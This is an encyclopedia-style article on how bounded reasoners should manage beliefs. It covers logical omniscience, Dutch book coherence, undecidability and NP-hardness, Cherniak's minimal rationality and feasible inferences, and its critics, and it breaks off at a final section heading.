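# Minimal rationality, feasible inference and logical induction as standards for bounded reasoners

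## What a perfect reasoner would do, and why none exists

A bounded reasoner is anything that forms beliefs with limited time, memory and skill, which includes every person and every computer. Philosophers and theoretical computer scientists study how such a reasoner should manage its beliefs. They usually start with a reasoner that has no limits, because logic and probability theory already describe one. The proposals for bounded reasoners differ largely in how much of that description they keep.

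### What three beliefs commit a person to

Suppose Ana has only three beliefs about tomorrow: that it will rain (p), that if it rains, the match will be off (if p then q), and that if the match is off, the pub will be full (if q then r). The first two imply that the match will be off (q), which together with the third implies that the pub will be full (r). A set of beliefs has *deductive closure* when it contains everything that follows from it. Ana's set doesn't, because q and r are missing.

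Her beliefs must also be consistent, meaning that they can all be true together. Her three beliefs are consistent. But if the landlord tells her that the pub will not be full and she believes him, she has four beliefs that cannot all be true. She has to give one up, and logic does not determine which. She might reject the forecast, the landlord's claim, or either of the conditionals.

Ana's beliefs are still not closed after she adds q and r. "If p then r" also follows, as do "p and q", "p and r" and every longer conjunction. From p alone it follows that p or s, whatever s may be, so Ana ought to believe that it will rain or Napoleon was born in Peru, and there are infinitely many choices of s. Every truth of logic also follows from any belief, because there is no case in which the belief is true and the truth of logic is false. The closure of three beliefs about the weather and a pub is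 therefore infinite, and nearly all of it is useless to her. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so if Ana kept all four beliefs and then closed the set, she would believe every sentence of her language and its negation.

Philosophers call a reasoner *logically omniscient* if it believes every logical consequence of what it believes and is certain of every logical truth. Such a reasoner can still be wrong about empirical facts, such as whether it is raining. But it can never discover a theorem, because once it accepts the axioms of mathematics it already believes everything provable from them, including Fermat's Last Theorem. Mathematicians who accepted suitable axioms early in the twentieth century had no proof of that theorem until the 1990s.

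### The same demand on probabilities

Ana is probably not certain of the forecast, but the requirements on degrees of belief are about as demanding as those on beliefs held with certainty. *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists three axioms of probability: no probability is below 0, a tautology has probability 1, and the probability of "A or B" is the probability of A plus the probability of B when A and B exclude each other. A tautology is a sentence that is true because of its "and", "or" and "not" alone, such as "it will rain or it won't". Some authors strengthen the second axiom to cover all logical truths, and *coherence* here means agreement with the axioms in that stronger form.

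Coherence requires that the probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that a sentence be at least as probable as any sentence it follows from. Say Ana gives each of her three beliefs a probability of 0.9. If the pub is not full, at least one of the three is false, and the chance of that is at most 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3. So she must give r a probability of at least 0.7. To do this she has to notice that r follows from her beliefs, which closure also required.

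The best-known argument for coherence is that a person whose probabilities are incoherent can be made to lose money whatever happens. It goes back to Frank Ramsey, and Bruno de Finetti developed it in the 1930s and gave coherence its name. The argument assumes that a person who gives a sentence probability 0.40 regards 40 cents as a fair price for a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and will buy or sell at that price. If Ana gives 0.40 to "the train will be late" and 0.40 to "the train will not be late", a bookie can buy both bets from her for 80 cents. Exactly one of the two sentences is true, so Ana has to pay out $1 and loses 20 cents whether or not the train is late. If her prices had been 60 cents each, the bookie could have sold her both bets for $1.20, and she would have collected $1.

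A *Dutch book* is a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own probabilities but together guarantee that the person loses. The Dutch book theorem is that one exists against anyone whose betting prices break the probability axioms. In 1955, John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman independently proved a converse, that with suitable limits on the bets allowed, nobody can make a Dutch book against prices that obey the axioms. Philosophers disagree about whether exposure to a certain loss shows that a person is irrational.

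The theorem applies to bets on logical truths as well as bets on trains. If Ana prices a bet on a difficult logical truth at 70 cents, a bookie can buy it from her and she will lose 30 cents, since the statement cannot turn out false. But the bookie can count on the money only if he knows that the statement is a logical truth, which may be hard to establish.

### Logic that no procedure can settle

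The size of the closure does not by itself prevent Ana from believing all of it. Anyone who can add can work out any sum of two whole numbers without having stored them all, and perhaps Ana could believe the consequences of her beliefs in the same way, by working each one out on request. She would then need a method that takes any sentence and determines, after finitely many steps, whether it follows from her beliefs.

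No such method exists for first-order logic, the logic of "all", "some" and relations between things, which is rich enough to state most of mathematics. A first-order sentence is *valid* if it is true however one interprets its names and predicates. David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would decide whether any given first-order sentence is valid. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each showed in the 1930s that there is none, a result usually called Church's theorem. According to *Computational Complexity Theory*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, each of them defined a precise model of computation, argued informally that it covers every step-by-step procedure, and then proved that no procedure in the model decides validity.

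One proof that no general test for first-order validity exists uses computer programs. For any program, one can write a first-order sentence that is valid exactly if the program eventually stops, so a test for validity would also be a test for stopping. No general test for stopping can exist, because somebody could use it to build a program that runs the test on its own code and then does the opposite of what the test predicts.

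Every valid sentence has a proof, and a systematic search through all possible proofs will eventually find it. If the sentence is not valid, the search may go on forever, and in general no amount of searching without success shows whether a proof will turn up later or doesn't exist. Ana faces the same problem when she asks whether a conclusion follows from her beliefs, or whether her beliefs are consistent, because for a finite set of first-order beliefs both questions can be restated as questions about validity. A faster computer does not help, because the theorem holds for anything that works by following a procedure, however much time and memory it has.

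Some programs do assign coherent probabilities to first-order sentences. For example, a program could give probability 1 to every sentence that is true in a world with a single object, and 0 to every other sentence. It would never break an axiom, because checking what is true of one object is a finite task, but it would also be certain that only one thing exists. No program can give probability 1 to every logical truth and less than 1 to every other sentence, since its answers would amount to a procedure for deciding validity. So no program can be coherent and also stay uncertain about everything logic leaves open, which is presumably what people wanted from a perfect reasoner.

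### Logic that takes too long

Ana's beliefs about the match can be expressed in propositional logic, which treats whole sentences as units and joins them with "and", "or", "not" and "if". Unlike first-order logic, it has a decision procedure. She writes out a truth table with eight lines, one for each way of making p, q and r true or false. Her three beliefs are all true only on the line where p, q and r are all true, so the beliefs are consistent and r follows from them. If she added "not r", the beliefs would be inconsistent, because no line would make all four true.

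Each new independent sentence doubles the number of lines in the table. Ten sentences require 1,024 lines, and the 140 independent beliefs in an example by the philosopher Christopher Cherniak require about 1.4 × 10⁴².

A method runs in *polynomial time* if the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size n, such as n² or n³. It takes *exponential time* if the number grows like 2ⁿ. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in polynomial time. NP is the class of problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time, whether or not anyone can find one that fast. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of looking for 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another (*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Checking a proposed group means looking at 44,850 pairs, which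 a computer can do quickly, but nobody knows a way of finding such a group that is much faster than trying them all. A problem is *NP-complete* if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP.

| n | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
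| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

At a billion steps a second, the 2ⁿ method takes about 13 days when n is 50 and about 40 trillion years when n is 100. The n² method takes a hundred-thousandth of a second when n is 100.

Testing propositional beliefs for consistency is NP-complete. The problem, known as SAT (for "satisfiability"), is to determine whether any line of the truth table makes all the sentences true. Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved in the early 1970s that every problem in NP can be translated into it. Deciding what follows from a set of beliefs is just as hard in practice, because a conclusion follows exactly when adding its negation makes the beliefs inconsistent. A fast test for either question would therefore also settle the other.

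A polynomial-time test exists if and only if P equals NP, which was still an open question when Fortnow wrote in December 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists believe P does not equal NP. If those computer scientists are right, no method can check every set of propositional beliefs for consistency in polynomial time, though many particular sets, including Ana's, are easy to check.

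A smaller advance came in October 2026, when OpenAI published a proof that SAT does not need fully exponential time if its clauses have a fixed maximum length. The method takes a number of steps equal to 2 raised to a power that grows slightly more slowly than the number of variables. That is still far more than polynomial, and according to *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the method gives nothing new for some other NP-complete problems, such as finding the shortest tour through a list of cities. It also doesn't help in practice. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method is just exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input a computer could store.

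So a finite reasoner falls short of the ideal for two largely unrelated reasons. In first-order logic, Church's theorem rules out any general method for deciding whether a conclusion follows from given premises, however much time the reasoner has. Propositional logic has such a method, but the reasoner lacks the time to carry it out. A better algorithm might reduce the time needed.

### Having beliefs and reasoning well

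How much this matters depends on what the standard of rationality is for. It can set the conditions for having beliefs at all, or it can measure how well something that has beliefs reasons. The first use is like the rules of chess, and the second is like the advice in a chess manual. Someone who moves a bishop like a rook is breaking the rules, so she isn't playing chess, even badly.

A woman says that the bridge is down and that this road leads only to the bridge, then hurries along the road to get across the river. Doing this once would be absent-minded, but if everything she professed had as little bearing on what she went on to conclude and do, other people would lose their grounds for saying that she believed any of it. A student who accepts the axioms of geometry but misses a consequence ten steps away still believes the axioms.

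Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett both argued that having beliefs requires some degree of consistency. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* gives the example of Albert, who believes p, believes that p entails q, and believes that q is false. No possible world fits all three beliefs, so it is hard to say what Albert takes the world to be like, and one might conclude that he has no view of it. But nearly everyone is inconsistent in this way about something, so hardly anyone would count as having beliefs if perfect consistency were required, and no one would if logical omniscience were required.

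The ideal of a perfect reasoner can still be used to grade reasoners even though nobody meets it, just as a test can rank the people who take it even if no one gets full marks. The fact that no one can meet the ideal makes it the wrong standard for judging people only if they are not at fault for failing to do what they cannot do, and philosophers dispute whether that premise holds for beliefs.

There are four views about which standard to apply, given these difficulties. Cherniak holds that an agent must make some of the sound and apparently useful inferences open to it and remove some of its inconsistencies, but not necessarily all of either. Defenders of the ideal keep logical omniscience and coherence as the standard for good reasoning and use human limits to explain why people fall short. A third view defines rationality as the best use of limited resources, so a program is rational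 if no other program that could run on the same machine, in the same environment, would do better. The fourth, the logical induction criterion, limits the bookie to betting strategies that run in polynomial time. A reasoner may start out ignorant of most logical truths, provided that no such strategy, trading against the reasoner's changing probabilities, can keep its possible losses bounded while its possible gains grow without limit.

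## Cherniak's minimal rationality: some inferences, but not all

People predict one another's actions all day, usually correctly. Cherniak (1981), in *Minimal Rationality*, gives an example from Sherlock Holmes. Holmes wants to find out where an opponent has hidden a photograph, so he has Watson throw a smoke bomb into the room and shout "fire" while the opponent is next door. The opponent runs in and takes the photograph from its hiding place. Few people would have thought of the trick, but anyone who hears the plan can see why it should work. The opponent wants to keep the photograph, believes that fire would destroy it, and will presumably act on that desire and belief.

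The last step assumes that the opponent is rational, at least to some degree. Cherniak argues that a creature needs some rationality to have beliefs and desires at all, but much less than most philosophers had supposed. Part of this view goes back to his doctoral thesis at Berkeley, *Beliefs and Logical Abilities* (1977), and he expanded the view in a 1986 book, also called *Minimal Rationality*.

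### The ideal and the minimal conditions

Cherniak calls an action *apparently appropriate* if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would tend to satisfy the agent's desires. The beliefs may be false, so the opponent who rescues a photograph from a harmless smoke bomb still acts in an apparently appropriate way. Inferences count as actions here, and an inference is apparently appropriate, or apparently useful, if, according to the agent's beliefs, it would help in choosing what to do.

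Cherniak then states an ideal and a minimal version of the requirements for having a given set of beliefs and desires. An inference is "sound" if its conclusion follows from its premises.

| | Ideal condition | Minimal condition |
|---|---|---|
| General rationality | The agent would undertake all the actions that are apparently appropriate. | The agent would attempt some of those actions, but not necessarily all. |
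| Inference | The agent would make all the sound inferences from its beliefs that are apparently appropriate. | The agent would make some of those inferences, but not necessarily all. |
| Consistency | The agent would eliminate any inconsistency that arose among its beliefs. | The agent would eliminate some of the inconsistencies that arose, but not necessarily all. |

The minimal inference condition follows from the general one. Suppose a man who does not want to die lives below a dam. He believes that it is raining, that the dam will break if it rains, and that he will drown if it breaks. If he never drew useful conclusions from his beliefs, he would not conclude that the dam was going to break, and he would not run, except on a whim. He would never act because of any of his other supposed beliefs either, so he would fail the general condition.

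To draw useful conclusions, the man has to be able to pick questions worth answering and answer some of them. Cherniak describes a "heuristic imbecile" that lacks the first ability. Given a belief p, it derives "p and p", then "p and p and p", and so on. These inferences are all valid, but they would not lead it to leave the area below the dam before the water came.

The minimal consistency condition has a similar basis. If a person could hold any number of inconsistent beliefs, then for any belief Holmes used to predict their actions, they might also hold an incompatible one and act on that instead. Ruling out direct contradictions such as p and not-p would not be enough, because the same problem arises with p, "if p then q" and not-q.

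All of these are necessary conditions. Cherniak leaves open whether a creature that meets them has all the logical ability that belief requires.

### The argument from both ends

Cherniak argues for the minimal conditions by ruling out what lies on either side of them.

The least demanding theory of belief requires no rationality at all. It identifies a person's beliefs with the statements the person would affirm. Bertrand Russell held a private version, in which believing something consists in having it come to mind with a feeling of assent. Under this theory, someone could affirm that it is raining and that the dam will break if it rains, then draw no conclusion, take no action, and affirm the opposite as well. From that person's beliefs, Holmes could predict which sentences the person would agree to and almost nothing else. Nothing the person did could show that Holmes was wrong about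 the beliefs. People do predict one another from their beliefs, and sometimes find that they have misjudged those beliefs, so they must be assuming more than this theory does.

The ideal conditions are at the high end. The ideal inference condition is weaker than deductive closure, because it leaves out useless consequences, such as Ana's conclusion that either it will rain or Napoleon was born in Peru. But nobody applies even this condition in practice. By 1981, many people had long wanted to know whether Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, follows from the accepted axioms of number theory. They had not found out, but no one concluded that they did not believe the axioms.

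Anyone who applied the ideal condition would have to conclude that no human has any beliefs. They would then lose their only practical way of predicting people, since nobody can work out what a driver will do from the state of the driver's neurons. Cherniak calls this attitude "a sulk because of human finitude". Even a creature that had the resources of the whole galaxy until the heat death of the universe could not meet the condition, because it would still be finite. It would also be irrational to try, because someone who insisted on finding every useful consequence of their beliefs before leaving the house would be overwhelmed by the task.

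Economists sometimes defend perfect rationality as a harmless simplification, like the perfectly elastic, dimensionless molecules of the ideal gas laws. Cherniak thinks it is often more like phlogiston, the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off. When the best action depends on a deduction as hard as Goldbach's conjecture, a real agent can do no better than chance at choosing it. Cherniak adds that theorists easily miss this mismatch between ideal and real agents because they cannot work out the best action either.

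In *Idealisation, naturalism, and rationality*, Hooker (1994) distinguishes reversible idealisations, which simplify only in quantity, from degenerate ones, which are irreversible, and applies this general distinction to Cherniak's arguments. An engineer who has ignored friction can add it back to the equations later, but it is hard to see what correction would turn a reasoner that finds all of mathematics trivial into a mathematician.

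### Useless inferences and random ones

An agent may also skip most of the inferences it could easily make. Ana can infer "it will rain or Napoleon was born in Peru" from "it will rain" in a second or two, and then do the same with Chile. She has no reason to make either inference, and each takes time she could spend working out whether to book a table. Cherniak remarks that a person could waste a whole lifetime on such inferences. He concludes that a rational person skips the great majority of sound, feasible inferences.

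It matters a lot which inferences a person skips. If Ana chose her inferences at random, she would almost never draw a useful one, because so many of the consequences of her beliefs are useless. In practice she would be no better off than the creature that derives "p and p". She could not act on her beliefs, so by Cherniak's conditions she would not be an agent.

A creature that acted at random would eventually do some of the things that suit any given set of beliefs and desires, so it would pass the minimal test for every such set. To exclude it, Cherniak adds a requirement of "negative rationality", which says that the agent must also refrain from enough of the actions that do not suit its beliefs and desires. An agent also cannot always use further reasoning to choose what to infer, because then it would never start. He supposes that habit and natural selection determine much of what it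 infers.

### Beliefs in mind and beliefs in storage

A reasoner can fail to make even an easy, useful inference. For example, Jones might prove early in a long proof that a = b, and later that b = c. He would say yes if asked whether either is true, yet he may be stuck when he wonders whether a = c.

Cherniak (1983), in *Rationality and the Structure of Human Memory*, explains this with a model of memory, versions of which psychologists had used for at least a century. Short-term memory holds what a person is thinking about at the moment. He puts its capacity at about six items, each of which fades within half a minute unless the person keeps repeating it. Everything else is in long-term memory, which has no practical size limit. Only beliefs in short-term memory can serve as premises or affect what the person does. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites both George Miller's 1956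 estimate of about seven items and later work by Cowan that suggests perhaps four, so the capacity may be smaller than Cherniak thought, but his argument requires only that it be small.

So Jones believes both equations, but he does not have both in mind when he asks whether a = c. If a colleague reminded him of the two proofs together and he still denied that a = c, the colleague would think he was joking or had not understood. People therefore apply a stricter standard to beliefs someone is thinking about than to stored beliefs.

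The psychologist W. J. McGuire had described something similar as the "Socratic effect". Merely asking people to state their beliefs on logically related matters makes them notice conflicts, and their beliefs become more consistent. McGuire took this to be a claim about human psychology that needed experimental support. Cherniak argues that something like it must hold for any creature with separate long-term and short-term memory. Stored beliefs hardly interact, so contradictions build up among them and useful conclusions go undrawn. The creature can fix these problems only in short-term memory. If its reasoning there were no better than the minimum required of its beliefs as a whole, the whole would fall below that minimum. This argument seems right, but it does not predict how large the effect is or how long it lasts, which experiments can measure.

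The way long-term memory is organized also causes lapses. Smith wants to know whether a gasoline tank is empty, so he holds a lighted match near it and looks inside. He is not suicidal, and he knows that a flame can ignite gasoline. He also knows that the match has a flame, since he would not touch the tip. According to Cherniak, people file their beliefs by topic and search only the files that seem relevant. Smith needed light, so he searched under "means of illumination" and found the match, but he did not search under "means of ignition", where he had filed his belief about gasoline.

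It is simpler to say that Smith still believed that the match had a flame, but failed to connect this with another belief, than to say that he stopped believing it at the fatal moment. He was, after all, keeping his fingers away from the flame. People act against their beliefs so often, out of forgetfulness or haste, that if each lapse meant a lost belief, they would be changing their minds back and forth all day. Cherniak suspects that the lost-belief explanation appeals mainly to philosophers who already think that a believer must draw every useful conclusion.

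Experts make the same kind of mistake. At least a decade before Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin, many microbiologists knew that molds cause clear spots in bacterial cultures and that a clear spot means no bacteria are growing there. They did not consider that molds might release an antibacterial substance. Cherniak guesses that they had filed the fact about molds under contamination, as a practical nuisance, and the fact about clear spots under microbiological theory.

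People still need the files, because long-term memory is too large to search in full for every decision, and recalling beliefs at random would leave thought and action unconnected. David Hume called the ability to bring the right idea readily to mind "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". Cherniak explains it as a search through one likely file. Each search is slow if the files are too large, but if they are too small, the belief a person needs will often be in another file. A person with a few large files and strong barriers between them would be more like two people than one.

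Cherniak writes that "global rationality requires some local irrationality". He claims that a creature with a huge long-term memory and a tiny working memory has to strike some balance, but not that human memory strikes the best one.

### The preface paradox

An author believes every statement in her book and writes in the preface that some of them are bound to be wrong. The preface paradox arises when a person takes the same attitude to everything they believe. Let F be the added belief that at least some of their beliefs are false. F is very probably true. But once the person accepts F, their beliefs cannot all be true, because if they were, F would be true and at least one of them would be false. It seems reasonable to accept F, even though it seems unreasonable to make one's beliefs inconsistent on purpose.

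Cherniak points out that whether a person can sensibly say "some of my beliefs are false" (call this statement F) depends on how many beliefs she is talking about. If she believes p and says that a belief in the set containing only p is false, she contradicts herself, and a set of two beliefs is no better. When the set contains everything she believes, the statement sounds sensible. Cherniak's explanation is that nobody can list all their beliefs, let alone compare those stored in different files in memory, so a person's beliefs are very likely inconsistent already and accepting F does little further harm. The philosopher Keith Lehrer had advised against accepting F because it would guarantee inconsistency. On Cherniak's view, a person who takes this advice gives up a probable truth to protect a consistency she almost certainly does not have.

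An inconsistency also does less harm to someone who draws only useful conclusions, because they have no reason to infer everything that follows from a contradiction.

This removes much of the paradox for human beings, which is all that Cherniak claims. Some of it remains for a reasoner with perfect memory and perfect logic. If such a reasoner has a thousand consistent beliefs, each with an independent 99% chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 1 in 23,000. It therefore has excellent grounds for F, but accepting F would make its beliefs inconsistent. The difficulty comes from fallible evidence, so a theory of memory does not help with it.

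### How much is "some"?

"Some" inferences could be any number between none and all. Dennett had asked what could guide anyone who set a minimum standard "at something less than perfection". Smithies, Lennon and Samuels raise a similar worry in *Delusions and Madmen*, where they count Cherniak among the many philosophers who hold that a believer must be at least minimally rational. They do not demand a precise threshold, but they warn that the requirement may be empty unless we can say something about how much rationality is enough.

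Cherniak accepts that his conditions are vague. A person can miss any given inference, with the possible exception of a few obvious ones, and still have beliefs. But vague terms still rule things out. Telling a visitor that an antique chair is fragile is useful even without measuring how much weight it can bear, and measuring would take too long to warn the visitor before they sat down. Similarly, "some" is precise enough to exclude the man who never draws a useful conclusion, and the minimal inference condition excludes the creature that derives "p and p".

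Cherniak replies to Dennett that the standard depends on the psychology of the particular subject. People who attribute beliefs have a rough idea of which inferences are hard for human beings and how memory works. If someone is thinking "if I play the trumpet, the landlord will be angry" and, at the same moment, "I am playing the trumpet", it would be very strange for them not to conclude that the landlord will be angry. The failure would count for less if they had not yet put the two beliefs together. Failing to make an inference that would take a human being longer than the universe will last does not count at all.

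Ranking inferences by difficulty is more useful for prediction than for deciding whether a creature has beliefs at all. The ranking shows which failures are worse than others, but not how many bad failures a creature can have before it stops having beliefs, and Cherniak gives no figure. This hardly matters for adult humans, who are well above the minimum wherever it lies, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether a spider has beliefs.

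### What a believer must do and what a good reasoner should do

Minimal rationality is Cherniak's condition for having beliefs, and a person can meet it without reasoning well. He has a separate norm for reasoning well, which he calls pragmatic rationality. By that norm, a person ought to make all and only the sound inferences that are feasible for them and apparently useful.

Suppose a mathematician has proved p and that p implies q, and has been using both results. She needs q to finish another proof but has not noticed that she already has it. She still believes p, because people do not lose their beliefs through an ordinary oversight. But she has made a mistake, and she is open to criticism for it under the norm. The logician Jaakko Hintikka had set a much stricter norm, on which it is irrational to believe p and not believe q if p implies q. Cherniak objects that the person may be unable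 to infer q, or that inferring it may not be worth the trouble.

Cherniak's "some, but not all" describes what it takes to have beliefs. His standard for reasoning well is much more demanding, closer to making all the useful inferences the agent can feasibly make. Anyone who treats the minimal conditions as his account of good reasoning will find it far too lenient.

Cherniak often mentions that time spent on one inference is lost to others, but the norm as he states it does not rank useful inferences against each other. Ana may have time for any one of three useful inferences before the match starts, but not for all three. Each is feasible on its own, so by the wording of the norm she ought to make them all.

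### Does belief itself require rationality?

The argument from both ends starts from the fact that beliefs help to predict behaviour. A critic can accept this and still reject its conclusion. Knowing that Lars is Swedish helps to predict that he speaks Swedish, but he could be Swedish without speaking it. Similarly, perhaps believers are usually rational but don't have to be rational to have beliefs.

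Cherniak places the minimal conditions somewhere between definitions and ordinary findings, such as the capacity of short-term memory. He does not think it useful to regard them as definitions, but he considers them so central to any workable theory of belief that a few apparent counterexamples could not overturn them.

Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, gives a different explanation of why blatant irrationality makes people doubt that someone holds a belief. He argues against Dennett, who tied belief to full rationality. Stich cites an experiment by Peter Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird in which students saw four half-covered cards. They had to name the hidden halves they would need to see to tell whether every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right. Only five out of 128 got it right. Some of the others vigorously defended their wrong answers, and plainly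 believed them.

According to Stich, people who attribute beliefs assume only that the other person is like themselves in the relevant ways. They can understand a student who gets the card problem wrong because they can imagine making the same mistake. But they cannot imagine accepting a flat contradiction, so when someone seems to assert one, they suspect that they have misunderstood.

The experiment does not count against Cherniak, who also rejects full rationality. The rival explanation is a more serious challenge, because it would make the minimal conditions a fact about how human beings interpret creatures like themselves. The two accounts nearly always agree about human subjects, but they differ about creatures unlike human beings. Suppose a creature manages its life well and sees at a glance whether a long formula is consistent, but needs an hour to get from "p" and "if p then q" to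 "q". Cherniak can count it as a believer, because he leaves open whether there is any inference that every believer must be able to make. Under Stich's test, it counts against the creature that no human being can imagine making its errors.

This result seems wrong if the creature's supposed beliefs and desires keep predicting what it does. Stich could reply that the creature resembles humans in the way that matters, since it generally acts on its beliefs. But then the relevant similarity is hard to distinguish from minimal rationality. Stich admits that his account needs more detail, and Smithies and colleagues list his later work from 1990 among the defences of a rationality constraint on belief.

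Smithies and colleagues deny that any such constraint exists, however weak. They argue mainly against David Lewis, who held that the meaning of "belief" comes from everyday psychology, which credits people with at least a little rationality. Their argument starts from Capgras delusion, in which patients insist that an impostor has replaced someone close to them. Actual patients with delusions are irrational but not chaotic. One, who had the delusion of being dead, noticed that it was hot on a visit to South Africa and inferred that this must be hell. Such patients can still meet a weak enough condition of rationality.

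Some Capgras patients, however, live contentedly with the supposed impostor and show no concern for the missing spouse. Smithies and colleagues ask the reader to imagine a patient who feels the same conviction without it having any sensible effect on reasoning, speech or action, and then a creature whose convictions are all like that. They hold that this creature has beliefs, because a disposition to feel convinced of something is enough for believing it.

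That is close to Russell's feeling of assent, which Cherniak rejected because it would make beliefs useless for prediction. Smithies and colleagues can answer that a state may exist without being useful to observers, which is a fair answer to an argument that rests on prediction alone. They still have to explain what makes the patient's conviction about an impostor, when its effects don't distinguish it from a conviction about something else. They suggest that the way a conviction feels may help to fix its content, perhaps together with causal links to the outside world, but they leave the theory of content for another occasion. Someone who accepts Cherniak's conditions can explain content more easily, by appealing to what the person infers and does.

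## Which inferences count as feasible

Cherniak's minimal inference condition implies that an agent will make some of the useful inferences open to it, but does not specify which ones. Holmes had to predict a specific inference. His smoke bomb worked because the opponent only had to conclude that the photograph was in danger, which anyone who hears a shout of "fire" can do in a second. If the trick had required the opponent to solve a logic puzzle before the smoke cleared, it would probably have failed, but failing to solve the puzzle would not have made the opponent any less rational.

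In *Feasible Inferences* (1981), Cherniak argues that a complete psychology needs a theory of which inferences an agent will make from its beliefs, and that philosophers have largely overlooked this. Knowing what people believe and want, and that they are at least minimally rational, is not enough to predict what they will do.

A theory of feasible inferences also helps with the complaint that the minimal conditions are too permissive. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, an agent that removes a few of its inconsistent beliefs, but only on Tuesdays, meets the minimal consistency condition, though something is clearly wrong with it. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah worried in 1990 that such permissive conditions do not adequately describe what an agent is. With a theory of feasible inferences, an observer can demand more. If two conflicting beliefs are both in the agent's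 mind on a Wednesday, and agents of its kind easily notice such conflicts, its failure to notice this one counts heavily against it.

### Ranking inferences by difficulty

A *feasibility ordering* ranks inferences by how hard they are for a given kind of reasoner. Cherniak guessed that the easiest inference for people is from a conjunction to one of its parts, such as from "tigers and zebras are striped" to "tigers are striped". Hoek says in *Minimal Rationality and the Web of Questions* that Cherniak wavers over whether people make such inferences automatically or with very little effort. Solving a simple Sudoku is much harder, and deriving Fermat's Last Theorem from the axioms of arithmetic is far harder still. How far up the ranking a person gets depends on the time they have and what they can keep in mind.

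Some very short inferences are hard. Johnson-Laird gives this example: if the test is to continue, the turbine must be rotating fast enough; the turbine is not rotating fast enough; so the test is not to continue. He thinks that failure to make this deduction probably contributed to the Chernobyl disaster. He adds that individuals differ in their ability to make deductions, so an ordering of inferences by difficulty for "human beings" is at best an average.

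Hoek discusses a 2002 survey in which the psychologists Toplak and Stanovich gave people another short inference. Jack is looking at Kate, and Kate is looking at George. Jack is unmarried and George is married. Is an unmarried person looking at a married person? 86% answered that the information does not settle the question, but the answer is yes. If Kate is married, then Jack, who is unmarried, is looking at a married person. If she is unmarried, then she is looking at George, who is married.

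In *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability*, Baldi and Hosni (2022) describe a version of the puzzle with the married and unmarried people swapped. More than 80% of subjects got it wrong. Baldi and Hosni suggest that people give up because the puzzle includes no information about the person in the middle.

The survey measured how often people make the inference unprompted, and 86% did not. This does not show that the inference is beyond them. As Hoek notes, the answer becomes easy to see once someone adds that Kate is either married or unmarried, a truth of logic that gives no new information about her. Anyone who wants to predict behaviour needs the 86% figure. But to judge whether people ought to have found the answer, one would also want to know how many could find it with more time, which the survey does not show.

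### An agent with a different ordering

Cherniak claims that very little of the human ordering can be shown a priori (without observation or experiment) to hold for all agents. We can easily imagine an agent for which the ordering does not hold.

A creature might store its beliefs as a truth table, cross out every line that those beliefs exclude, and test each conclusion by reading through the remaining lines. For this creature, the turbine argument would be no harder than the more familiar inference from "the test is to continue" to "the turbine must be rotating fast enough". It would also solve the puzzle about Kate easily, because its table already has separate lines for Kate married and Kate unmarried.

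Other inferences would be very slow. Suppose the creature believes that tigers and zebras are striped, and its table also covers 28 unrelated yes-or-no matters on which it has no opinion. About 268 million lines of the table then remain, and the creature has to read them all to conclude that tigers are striped, an inference a child could make at once.

Cherniak thinks that the logical ability an agent must have forms a cluster. An agent must be able to make some inferences, but no particular inference is required of every agent, just as a language needs words but no particular word. Rasmussen makes a similar claim about knowledge. We can't expect what a bounded agent knows to obey any closure principle, except the trivial one that it knows whatever it knows, but we can expect the agent to do some real reasoning.

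The cluster claim is less convincing when applied to particular logical words. If someone could never infer p from "p and q", it is hard to see why anyone would say that they believed "p and q" rather than "p or q". Cherniak could accept this. Such a person might have separate beliefs in p and in q but none of the form "p and q", and they would still be an agent, which is all the cluster claim requires.

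### Why not require every easy step?

One way to make "some" precise is to require all the easy inferences and none of the hard ones. But a rule that a rational agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs in a single step would require far more than easy inferences.

Suppose a rumour is going round eleven people, numbered 0 to 10. Let p₀ be "person 0 has heard the rumour", p₁ "person 1 has heard it", and so on. Ana believes p₀. She also knows who gossips with whom, so she believes "if p₀ then p₁", "if p₁ then p₂", and so on up to "if p₉ then p₁₀".

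1. From p₀ and "if p₀ then p₁", p₁ follows in one step, so the rule requires Ana to believe p₁.
2. She now believes p₁ and "if p₁ then p₂", so the rule requires her to believe p₂.
3. The same reasoning applies to p₃, p₄ and the rest, and the tenth use of the rule requires her to believe p₁₀.

The rule covers only single steps, but it has required Ana to believe something ten steps away. Any proof, however long, is a series of single steps, so the rule again requires full deductive closure. Bjerring and Skipper, in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience*, prove that this happens for any set of rules whose individual steps all count as trivial. Changing the number of steps makes no difference. If the rule covered everything within three steps, Ana would have to believe p₃, then p₆, then p₉, and then p₁₀.

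It follows that anyone who is not logically omniscient misses something trivial. If Ana does not believe p₁₀, then at some point in the chain she must believe one sentence and the conditional that leads to the next, but not the next sentence. The philosopher Mark Jago calls such gaps "epistemic oversights". He finds them bizarre but accepts that they exist, and he proposes that it is never determinate where they are, so nobody can rationally accuse Ana of a particular one. Bjerring and Skipper reject this proposal, and it does seem too strong. If Ana learned about the eleven people two seconds ago and has only got as far as person 3, she has no belief yet about person 4, which is neither indeterminate nor bizarre.

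### Leaving the amount open

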